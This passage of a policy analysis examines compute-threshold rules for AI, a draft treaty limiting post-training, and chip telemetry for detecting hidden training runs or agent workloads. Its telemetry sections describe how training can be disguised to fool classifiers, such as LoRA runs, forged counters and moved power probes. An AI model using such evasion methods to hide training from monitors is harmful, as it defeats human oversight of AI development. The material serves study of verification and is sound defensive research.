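Without a cumulative count, a developer could stop the base run just below a threshold and do the rest of the training afterward. The EU and the American states already prevent this when one developer does all the work. The remaining gap is that outside companies don't take on the EU's provider duties until they use a third of the original compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a lower cutoff for the American order then in force. In older models, fine-tuning began to improve performance by a statistically significant amount (about 2 percent) once it used 14.4 percent of the original compute, so they recommended counting it when it exceeded 15 percent. Composer 2.5 would easily exceed that cutoff, but the tutor and the operator would not, since each team added only about 3 percent. If regulators counted every operation, the tutor and the operator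 would each total 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the base run had used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, both would be above it.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to describing agents. Its rules for "derivatives" of large models extended to copies that someone had combined with other software. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's definition of a post-training modification included giving a model access to tools or data. That definition covers a scaffold, but it applies to an AI tutor with a calculator as fully as to an AI operator with a bank account.

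A complete count is also difficult to define. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists choices a legislature would face, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all later use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated work and abandoned branches, because developers could otherwise hide much of a project there. It also recommends excluding open resources. If those include open-weight models, a firm that starts from one would begin its count at zero.

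Even the existing rules are open to dispute. The European Commission lets the provider of a distilled model leave out the compute used to train the larger model, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as including it. Developers also report these totals themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check them.

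### Epoch AI's objections and later replies

The research institute Epoch AI, writing with policy staff from Google DeepMind in 2025, raised three objections to policies that rely on training compute.

One is that some operations add far more capability than others. Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o with less than a tenth as much additional compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose from 48 to 77 percent, while the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed it very little. A plain sum therefore understates what the later training did. Regulators could give post-training more weight:

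weighted total = C_pre + w × C_post

Here C_pre is the compute of the base run, C_post is the compute of later training, and w is the weight. With a weight of 10, the tutor and the operator would each have a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Their totals would differ only if regulators gave agent training a higher weight than mathematics training. To do that, regulators would first have to classify each run by type of training, which would leave little need for the total.

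Epoch AI also objected that developers use a lot of compute that the totals leave out. Making synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pre-training. The EU counts that compute, but Biden's order did not, and neither counted the compute used to train reward models. The third objection concerns the gains from tools and extra inference, which no measure of training compute can include.

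Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI still suggested using thresholds to choose which models to examine, and adding capability tests and rules for applications or organizations.

Later evidence supports some of this. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to become the larger part of training compute at the leading laboratories. Composer 2.5 shows that post-training as a whole can be the larger part, though Cursor has not said how much of it was reinforcement learning. On inference, Ruiloba Portilla judged in August 2026 that thresholds were still viable, but the analysis did not cover making repeated attempts and selecting among them. Ansari regards thresholds as necessary for finding powerful models but insufficient for governing their use. These replies are about how well compute measures capability, but even a perfect measure of capability would give the same result for a tutor and an operator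 of equal ability.

### A separate limit for post-training

The most detailed proposal for a lower limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would set three limits.

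| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues thought it impossible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training.

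This limit covers much more training than the EU's one-third rule. Composer 2.5's further training would be about 330 times the limit, and DeepSWE's run would probably need approval, although the single-machine Arctic-SWE run would not. The draft would prohibit both the tutor and the operator at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teams cut their training to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, both would need approval. Either team could also split its training into several smaller runs, unless successive runs on one model count together.

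The approval process is more informative than the FLOP limit. A developer must submit its training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. The treaty's technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology. The FLOP limit would trigger the inspection, but inspectors would learn what each team was trying to build from its training data, which would include simulated pupils for one project and a simulated bank account for the other.

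Approval would not determine how anyone used the finished model. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, so putting the approved tutor in a loop with tools would not count as training. The owner of the business assistant could also keep using an existing model, though anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

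Scher and colleagues left inference largely free so that people could keep the benefits of existing services such as ChatGPT, and because, as of August 2025, they did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence merely by running. They also thought it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and they expected controls on inference to be more invasive. But they accept that governments would have to control both training and inference if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference or substantially automate AI development. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so negotiators today could not rely on the assessment made then of what existing models can do.

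### A limit low enough to catch one machine

Arctic-SWE's reference run took at most 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP and probably several times less. A limit would have to be about 10^21 FLOP, or possibly lower, to catch runs like it. At least one treaty proposal, from Miotti and Wasil, sets the limit at 10^21 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists it as the lowest of the proposed limits, which range up to 10^25 FLOP.

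A machine with eight H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed performs 10^21 operations in less than four days. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, this would cost about $700. Applying the 6 × N × D formula to the invented projects below shows what else such a limit would cover.

| Project | Training compute in FLOP | Above 10^21? | Above 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on its letters (50 million tokens, three passes) | 7 × 10^18 | No | No |
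| A law firm fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on its files (100 million tokens, three passes) | 1.3 × 10^20 | No | Yes |
| A university group trains a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch (200 billion tokens) | 1.2 × 10^21 | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital trains a 70-billion-parameter model on medical text (4 billion tokens) | 1.7 × 10^21 | Yes | Yes |

A limit of 10^21 would exempt most ordinary fine-tuning but would cover much university research and the larger projects of hospitals and companies. A limit of 10^20 would begin to cover ordinary fine-tuning of large models.

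The number of machines gives a rough idea of officials' workload. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners outside China. At eight chips per machine, these owners would have 420,000 machines. If only one machine in a hundred did one such run a month, officials would have about 50,000 runs a year to review, excluding those by universities and firms that rent from the large cloud companies. American and Chinese inspectors could not attend them all. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden machines to become intractable as limits fall.

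Scher and colleagues set their lowest limit at 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Like any cap, this limit would have to keep falling as algorithms improved, by a factor of three a year on their estimate, until it reached the level of home computers. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, and the draft instead restricts research that would make training more efficient.

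### Adding expected inference

Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States and the EU consider inference when they calculate thresholds. The simplest method would be to add all the computation a developer expects a model to use after release. Suppose a million pupils each use 20,000 tokens a day with the tutor, and a single firm uses 10 million tokens with the operator.

| | Tutor | Operator |
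|---|---|---|
| Base run and reinforcement learning | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Inference per day | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Time until the total reaches 10^25 FLOP | About 2.6 years | About 5,200 years |

The tutor would come under the rule first because it is popular. Similarly, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if all use of continuously learning models counted as training, thresholds would become too broad to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

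A better method would count the inference used for each task, because that inference improves the result. Under Ord's rule of thumb, using 100 times the usual inference improves performance about as much as 25 times the training, so either model would perform like one trained with about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could allow for this when setting the threshold, as Ruiloba Portilla recommends. This would account better for capability, but the tutor and the operator would still get the same figure.

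Inference per instruction is a more promising sign of agency because it describes how a system runs. The tutor might use 5,000 tokens to answer a question, while the operator uses 10 million a day on one standing instruction. But a mathematics service could use just as many tokens searching all night for a proof and then stop. The developer also cannot know the figure before release, since it depends on customers' instructions.

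### Regulating the company

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that regulation focus mainly on the developer. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

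Their main argument is that many dangers come from what a company does rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. A rule that applies to companies can cover all of this without a legal definition of a new model. Covered developers might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, whether these came from training or from a scaffold.

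Suppose one large company builds both the tutor and the operator. The spending test covers the company, so it does not distinguish between the two systems. However, officials could require the company to report which of its products act autonomously, including any it uses only internally. A FLOP total would not give them that information. If two startups build the systems instead, the spending test covers neither.

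One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that attempts at evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading developers. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the largest companies would still need special rules, but admit that they do not have "any very good answer" for the rest.

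Training a capable agent already costs much less than their sample threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting chips for all of Cursor's further training of Composer 2.5 would cost about $23 million. A company could repeat that training several times a year and still spend far less than $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a compromise in which a developer that trains one model with 10^26 FLOP would have all its risky activities regulated. The American state laws already combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. Another version, described in Lawfare in 2026, would legally require every frontier developer to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organization. Critics fear that the organization would stifle innovation or be controlled by the industry. As long as membership depends on being a frontier developer, the organization's rules would not cover a firm that downloads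 an open-weight model and trains it to run a business.

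## What chip telemetry reveals about training and inference

Every rule discussed so far depends on someone reporting a training run, and a firm that trains a downloaded model on its own machines may tell nobody. But telemetry, which is measurements of a chip's power draw, memory use and data exchange, looks different in training and in inference. Workload classification uses telemetry to identify what kind of computation a chip is running. Inspectors would need something like it to enforce the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which restricts training but leaves inference largely free.

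### What training adds

The backward pass makes training take three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and roughly three times the energy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat this as a physical limit on evasion. An operator can spread the energy use over time or train less, but cannot train the model without the backward pass.

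This limit is less useful to an inspector than it sounds, because a power meter doesn't count tokens, and training on one million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as reading three million tokens for customers. Rahman and Tajdari also measured 286 deliberately awkward non-training workloads on one type of chip and calculated how many operations each performed per byte moved to or from memory. For 101 of them (35 percent), this ratio fell within the range typical of training. A single average can therefore mislead, so a classifier must also use changes in the readings over time.

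One such change comes at the end of each training step, when the chip adjusts the parameters. This weight update needs little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and rewrite every parameter it is training. It spends much of that time waiting for its memory, so it draws less power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update was the clearest sign of training in recordings of a chip's electric current.

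Training on many chips also produces regular traffic between them. Each chip processes different text and computes its own corrections to the parameters, which the chips then have to combine. Large models need traffic between chips during inference too, because one chip often cannot hold the whole model. For that reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the amount of traffic inside a server probably cannot distinguish training from inference. The timing of the traffic may be more informative.

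### Who can read the signals

| Signal | Who reads it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | Cloud provider | Show what a customer could have run, not what it did run |
| Power use and network traffic of a cluster | Cloud provider or data center operator | Customers can change the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
| Counters built into each chip | Software on the machine | Whoever controls the machine may be able to forge them |
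| Current in a chip's power cable | An inspector's probe | The inspector needs physical access |
| Power drawn by a whole facility | A meter outside the operator's control | Mixes the signals of many chips |
| Time a chip takes to solve a puzzle | An examiner on the network | Shows how busy the chip is, not what it is doing |

Cloud providers already hold much of this information. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, which said they often collect such data on clusters and individual machines to improve their services. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, but the researchers expected the largest training runs to be recognizable by their tens of thousands of chips, steady chip use, patterned internal traffic and limited contact with the internet.

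The number of chips is the easiest of these to check, but it would help less under a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates its feasibility there as low, because a country acting as a single customer could divide one large job into several that look harmless.

### What the 95 percent figure measured

Policy papers on this subject often cite an accuracy of 95 percent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Ansari, describes this figure as how accurately classifiers identify AI training, but the original experiment measured something else.

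Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, each labeled with the neural network it was training. The recordings contain seven readings for each chip, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, divided each recording into short windows, calculated the average and variation of the readings in each window, and trained standard classifiers on the results. The best classifiers correctly identified the kind of network more than 95 percent of the time.

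Every job in the labeled data was AI training, so the classifiers learned to distinguish, for example, an image recognizer from a language model, but were not trained to distinguish training from inference. The result still shows that coarse readings contain a surprising amount of detail about a job.

Heim and colleagues described the figure more accurately and added caveats. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, whereas real customers' usage varies much more. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

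### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether they could tell training from inference by reading nine counters that Nvidia builds into its chips. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the treaty draft. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent to and received from the host computer. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip or reveal the model's parameters or data.

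They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 | Fine-tuning language models, training image recognizers |
| Training, disguised | 421 | Attempts to make training look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

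The classifier was a random forest, which combines the answers of 400 decision trees. It used 166 statistics calculated for each window of time, such as the average power, its variation and how regularly it rose and fell. With 30-second windows, it identified whether a chip was training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed with 5-second windows.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly trained it on eight of nine chip types and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, and it scored above 99 percent every time. Classifiers trained on just one type did much worse, and those trained on a consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data center chips.

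The rarer training is, the larger the share of the classifier's alarms that are false. The classifier detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows and 100 of them contain training. The classifier would flag about 99 of those and about 303 windows without training, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Checking many windows from the same job before acting would remove random errors, but not errors caused by a legitimate service that consistently resembled training. The tests left out some common kinds of data center work, notably inference services with many simultaneous users.

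### Detection under disguise

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then designed new ways to disguise training and trained the classifier on the results. In the most informative test, they left one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on that family. The table gives the range of detection rates in each round.

| Round | Classifier trained only on undisguised work | Classifier trained on other disguises | Classifier trained on the same disguise |
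|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several chips | 72–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows how the classifier works | Not tested | 43–87% | 100% |

The average detection rate was 95.2 percent for unseen disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier, or 92.2 percent with the fifth round included. Gargiulo and Kulp later quoted 98.2 percent for unseen disguises, but that figure is for the whole collection of runs.

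The first column shows why it is risky to rely on a classifier tested only on honest customers. The other columns are more encouraging, especially for training on several chips at once, which is how developers train large models. Still, the same researchers designed both the disguises and the defense, and they used ordinary AI software on at most eight chips in one machine. An evader with specialized software or a larger cluster might do better or worse, but nobody has tested this.

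### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. The probe measures only current, while the counters give nine kinds of reading, but its measurements don't depend on the chip's software.

The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 percent. Accuracy was still about 95 percent with only one reading in every 256, so the high sampling rate mattered little. Most of the useful signal was in changes slower than 20,000 cycles a second.

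They added 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. When the classifier had seen the other three kinds, it caught at least 99 percent of three of them, but only 48 to 88 percent of the fourth. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a second check that looked for the weight update itself:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest current ÷ typical current)

Here the lowest current is the lowest 20-millisecond average, and the typical current is the median for the whole recording. During steady computation, the depth is close to zero. In the hardest disguised recordings, it was typically about 0.68, meaning the current briefly fell to about a third of its usual level. With this check, detection of the fourth kind rose to 98 percent or more. The researchers had set the check's threshold so that it raised no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it raised a few on recordings held out from that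 adjustment.

The inference in this experiment was also unusual because the models processed text but did not generate any, whereas a chatbot or an agent spends much of its time generating tokens one by one. Memory speed often limits token generation, and it also limits the weight update in training, so a detector that looks for the update might confuse the two more often in a real service.

Putting a probe on every chip in a large data center would also be hard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a facility's power use to study a meter placed farther from the chips. It concludes that such a meter could detect synchronous training, in which all the chips complete each step together, and that hiding the training would be expensive. This conclusion still needs to be tested at a real facility.

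### Light fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Disguised low-rank adaptation (LoRA) was the hardest case to detect in both experiments. LoRA keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so the weight update is shorter and shows up less clearly in the telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43 percent of these runs when it had not been trained on the disguise.

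LoRA is also one of the cheapest ways to adapt an existing model. A firm that wants its business assistant to write better emails or use a particular tool better might need only LoRA. Many more people can therefore afford this training, which is the hardest kind to detect, than can afford a large base training run.

The slowdown from disguising training also deters small projects less than large ones. In the four examples that Gargiulo and Kulp report, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. At the upper end, the same training would take more than three times as long. That would be prohibitive for a run that already occupies 10,000 chips for months, but a fine-tuning job that normally takes an hour or two would still finish the same day.

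Neither experiment included agentic reinforcement learning, in which most of the chips may be doing inference. In the Arctic-SWE project, six of the eight chips were. A classifier could correctly label those six as doing inference, yet all eight were part of a training run. Inspectors would have to find the other two chips and work out that all eight were part of the same run.

Ansari expects this kind of difficulty to grow. Workload classification depends on training and inference having distinct signatures, and these may become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

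### Testing a chip that nobody trusts

The counters are useless if the operator has altered the chip's software to return false values. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signals that might remain reliable even then. An outside examiner sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else.

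The experiments used two Nvidia chips, the older T4 and the H100, with and without a language model running at the same time. One puzzle for the H100 was to multiply large tables of numbers, the main operation in AI.

| Running alongside the puzzle | Average time to solve it on an H100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 seconds |
| Model using 2 GB of memory | 3.0 seconds |
| Model using 9 GB | 3.8 seconds |
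| Model using 48 GB | 4.7 seconds |

In another test, random data fills 60 GB of the chip's memory, and an examiner asks questions about it at unpredictable times. The H100 in the experiment had 96 GB, so making room for a 48 GB model meant moving some of the data to the host computer's slower memory. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer with data in the host's memory than with all of it in the chip's, a delay the examiner could measure over a network.

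Constant puzzles use power and slow down legitimate work, while the memory test uses little power but occupies most of an expensive chip's memory. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate error rates, and they describe the results as indications rather than proof. They tested the puzzles only against inference, so their results show that an examiner can detect a busy chip but do not show whether the examiner can tell if it is training.

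### What makes a reading trustworthy

How much protection the telemetry needs depends on who might want to falsify it. A customer who rents chips from a cloud provider controls its own programs but not the machine underneath, so the provider can read the counters itself. A company or government that owns the data center controls everything, including the software that reads the counters. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements:

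- The monitoring program must read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, and each report must be tied to a fresh request so that the operator cannot resend old readings from innocent work.
- The machine must prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program, since a substitute could label everything as inference.

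Current hardware does not reliably provide all this. Rahman acknowledges in *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, posted on the funding site Manifund, that weaknesses in Nvidia's software and in operating systems could let an evader insert false readings. Monfared and colleagues write that researchers have repeatedly broken commercial systems designed to protect computations from a machine's owner, in Nvidia's case at low cost.

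Measurements taken outside the chip avoid some of these problems. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 kinds of work on a desktop computer and compared the chip's counters with a smart plug at the wall. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. In some disguised runs, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy and the chip's counters could not register that activity. Rahman also plans to test thermal cameras, microphones and magnetic sensors.

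Such equipment has to stay under the inspector's control. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe like theirs would need tamper protection and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Otherwise, an owner could avoid detection without forging anything, by unclipping the probe or moving it to a chip doing harmless work.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose collecting a different kind of evidence by putting taps on every data cable leaving a cluster. The taps would record a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the data. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *A system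 overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a larger system that would use captured evidence to check, among other things, whether a cluster was doing training or inference.

### How soon regulators could use it

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no basic research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

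| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for picking out AI work |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Secure hardware that certifies what a chip ran | Requires R&D |
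| Counting operations on the chip itself | Requires R&D |

The ratings for classification and power monitoring are already somewhat dated. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, or published false alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The experiments from June and September have begun to fill both gaps, though only for single chips and small groups of chips.

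Counting operations on the chip would be the most direct way to check a training-compute threshold. Ansari describes one design that spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The larger obstacles are building the circuits, protecting them from attack and waiting for new chips to replace old ones. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. If work began now, such chips would become widespread sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

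That schedule leaves little spare time, because governments can require new circuits fairly easily only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari's rough estimates of when this advantage will erode range from 2032 to 2036.

Ansari also argues that the hardware can be breakable, as long as breaking it costs companies more than obeying the rule. A national laboratory could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip, but doing so to thousands of chips would be slow and leave traces for inspectors to find.

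### Where a perfect detector would stop

If these problems were solved and an inspector's detector never made a mistake, it would report inference at all four firms that run identical copies of one model, for the translation form and the résumé scorer as well as for the programming assistant and the business assistant. It would report training for both the team training the mathematics tutor and the team training the autonomous operator.

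The detector would make large training runs much harder to conceal, and it might expose some of the smaller runs that turn a model into a better agent. But running the business assistant involves no training, so an inspector would have to distinguish one kind of inference from another to single it out.

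## Whether hardware signals could tell an agent from a service

Writers on chip monitoring use the term "workload classification" for several tasks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses it to mean distinguishing AI training from other computing. Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier that separates AI from other work, then training from inference. Neither addresses whether a system doing inference is an agent or a bounded service.

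| Question | What differs on the chip | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is this AI or other computing? | The mix of operations, memory use and power draw | Several successful tests |
| Is this training or inference? | The backward pass and the weight update | Successful tests on small numbers of chips, weaker under some disguises |
| Is this an agent or a bounded service? | Nothing within a single call to the model; at most the number, timing and size of the calls | No published test found |

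Telling agents from services is harder because agents have no distinctive step like the backward pass in training. A chip handles each call to a language model in two phases. It processes the prompt in prefill, then generates the answer one token at a time in decode. Both phases work the same way whether the output is a tool call or a translated sentence.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded the current an H200 drew while running a small language model on permitted tasks, and the monitor flagged anything that didn't match. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference. But the permitted tasks were prefill, decode and idling, which are also all that a chip does when it runs an agent.

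The method might still help with a machine that runs one declared service. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged every window of prefill, so it can flag unfamiliar inference as well as training. An inspector could record a translation bureau's normal traffic and look for departures from it. Kimpson did not test this use, and a batch of unusually long contracts might raise the same alarm as an agent.

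### What agent traffic looks like

Researchers have begun to measure agent traffic because it strains the servers that run the models. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft's office products. One product, Deep Research, answers a request with a long loop of searches and model calls. Another, Enterprise Chat, also uses tools, but in much shorter loops.

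| Measure | Deep Research | Enterprise Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per user request | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Calls started by the software, not the user | 89% | 60% |
| Median calls per session | 13 | 3 |
| Calls in the longest 1% of sessions | 160 or more | 52 or more |
| Input tokens reused from earlier calls | 80% | 27% |
| Median pause between calls | 8.4 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

Agent sessions are clearly longer than chat sessions. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) lists an average of 2.3 turns per session in a large collection of chats and 11 to 47 in tests of agents. But a cutoff on length would still catch mostly chats. About 1 percent of the 13.2 million daily Enterprise Chat sessions, or about 132,000, have 52 calls or more. Deep Research had about 86,000 sessions a day with a median of 13 calls, so at most half of them, or about 43,000, could have reached 52. At least three-quarters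 of the sessions caught by a 52-call cutoff would therefore be chats. Some of those long chats may be fairly agent-like, since Arya and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree.

The same cutoff would miss the cake-box assistant, which made only five calls overnight, but catch a lawyer who asks a document service 60 questions about one long contract.

Pauses look more promising as a signal when an agent has a machine to itself. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a programming agent alone on a server with two Nvidia chips. Together the chips drew about 800 watts while the model was generating and about 150 watts while tools ran. An inspector with a power meter could see that pattern but could not tell from it whether the agent had an open-ended goal. This agent worked through separate tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so it was closer to a bounded batch coding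 service. Averaging power over time would hide even the pauses, because the chips averaged 785 watts with the agent and 802 watts in the busiest chat test.

A long gap in activity may mean that a tool is running or that a person is reading. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that only 4 percent of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but these took up 85 percent of all tool time. In Enterprise Chat, the median wait for a user's next message was about two and a half minutes.

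Each call an agent makes also repeats the history so far, so servers store intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. In Deep Research, the median input grew from about 10,000 tokens on the first call to 68,000 by the thirtieth. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SMetric* that servers could reuse more than 80 percent of the input on two Alibaba clusters for programming agents, compared with 54 to 62 percent in earlier data on chat.

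But reuse varies too much to be a reliable mark of an agent. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and found reuse of up to 99 percent in Claude Code but 1 percent or less in a research agent that often restructures its input. Reuse also depends on which server handles the next call. In Deep Research sessions, it averaged 89 percent when the call stayed on the same copy of the model and 29 percent when it went to another copy in the same region. A bounded service that answers many questions about one long document could also reuse nearly all its input.

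Bursts of parallel calls are another possible sign of an agent. Kimi K2.5 produces them when it creates helpers, and Wang and colleagues describe agents that split off sub-agents sharing the original session's text. But a translation service that splits a 300-page contract into 50 parts and submits them together would produce a similar burst, with the same instructions at the start of each part.

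A classifier that combined all these traces would probably do better than one that used only one. It would still struggle with a batch coding service that repairs 500 bugs overnight, each in its own loop, because that service would have long sessions, pauses for tools, growing inputs and parallel calls. The service is bounded because it stops at the end of the list, but an inspector watching the traffic would have to wait for it to stop to learn that.

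### Many users on one chip

Most of these measurements come from software logs, in which researchers can group calls into sessions, but chip telemetry contains no such grouping. Providers also process many requests together to use their chips efficiently, so while one agent waits for a tool, its chip processes other users' requests. On the Alibaba clusters, an average of 43 to 48 requests arrived per minute for each running copy of the model.

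If sessions are independent, the share of time in which none of them needs the chip is

idle share = (1 − a)^n

where a is the share of time for which each session needs the chip and n is the number of sessions. Suppose a is 20 percent. This is the share of its lifetime for which the median programming session was active in Chang and colleagues' production data, though their figure includes time spent running tools. With one session, the chip is idle 80 percent of the time. With 20 sessions it is idle about 1 percent of the time, and with 40 about 0.01 percent. The agent's pauses therefore almost disappear from the power reading. Luo and colleagues saw a similar leveling off in their chat tests, where power stayed between 792 and 802 watts at every rate from 4 requests a second upward.

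One agent's calls can also run on many machines. An average Deep Research session used 4.5 copies of models in three regions. The provider may not know which calls belong together. Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct the sessions afterward because requests arrive without a session label and the provider does not see the agent's internal logic.

Telemetry from a whole cluster might still suggest that much of its traffic comes from agents, but memory use would be a poor guide. Deep Research needs a lot of memory per session, but Enterprise Chat places a similar demand on the servers because it has about 349,000 smaller sessions open at once.

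### What Wave could identify

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to distinguishing kinds of inference on the chip itself. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identified families of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, using 24 performance counters. Reading those counters added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

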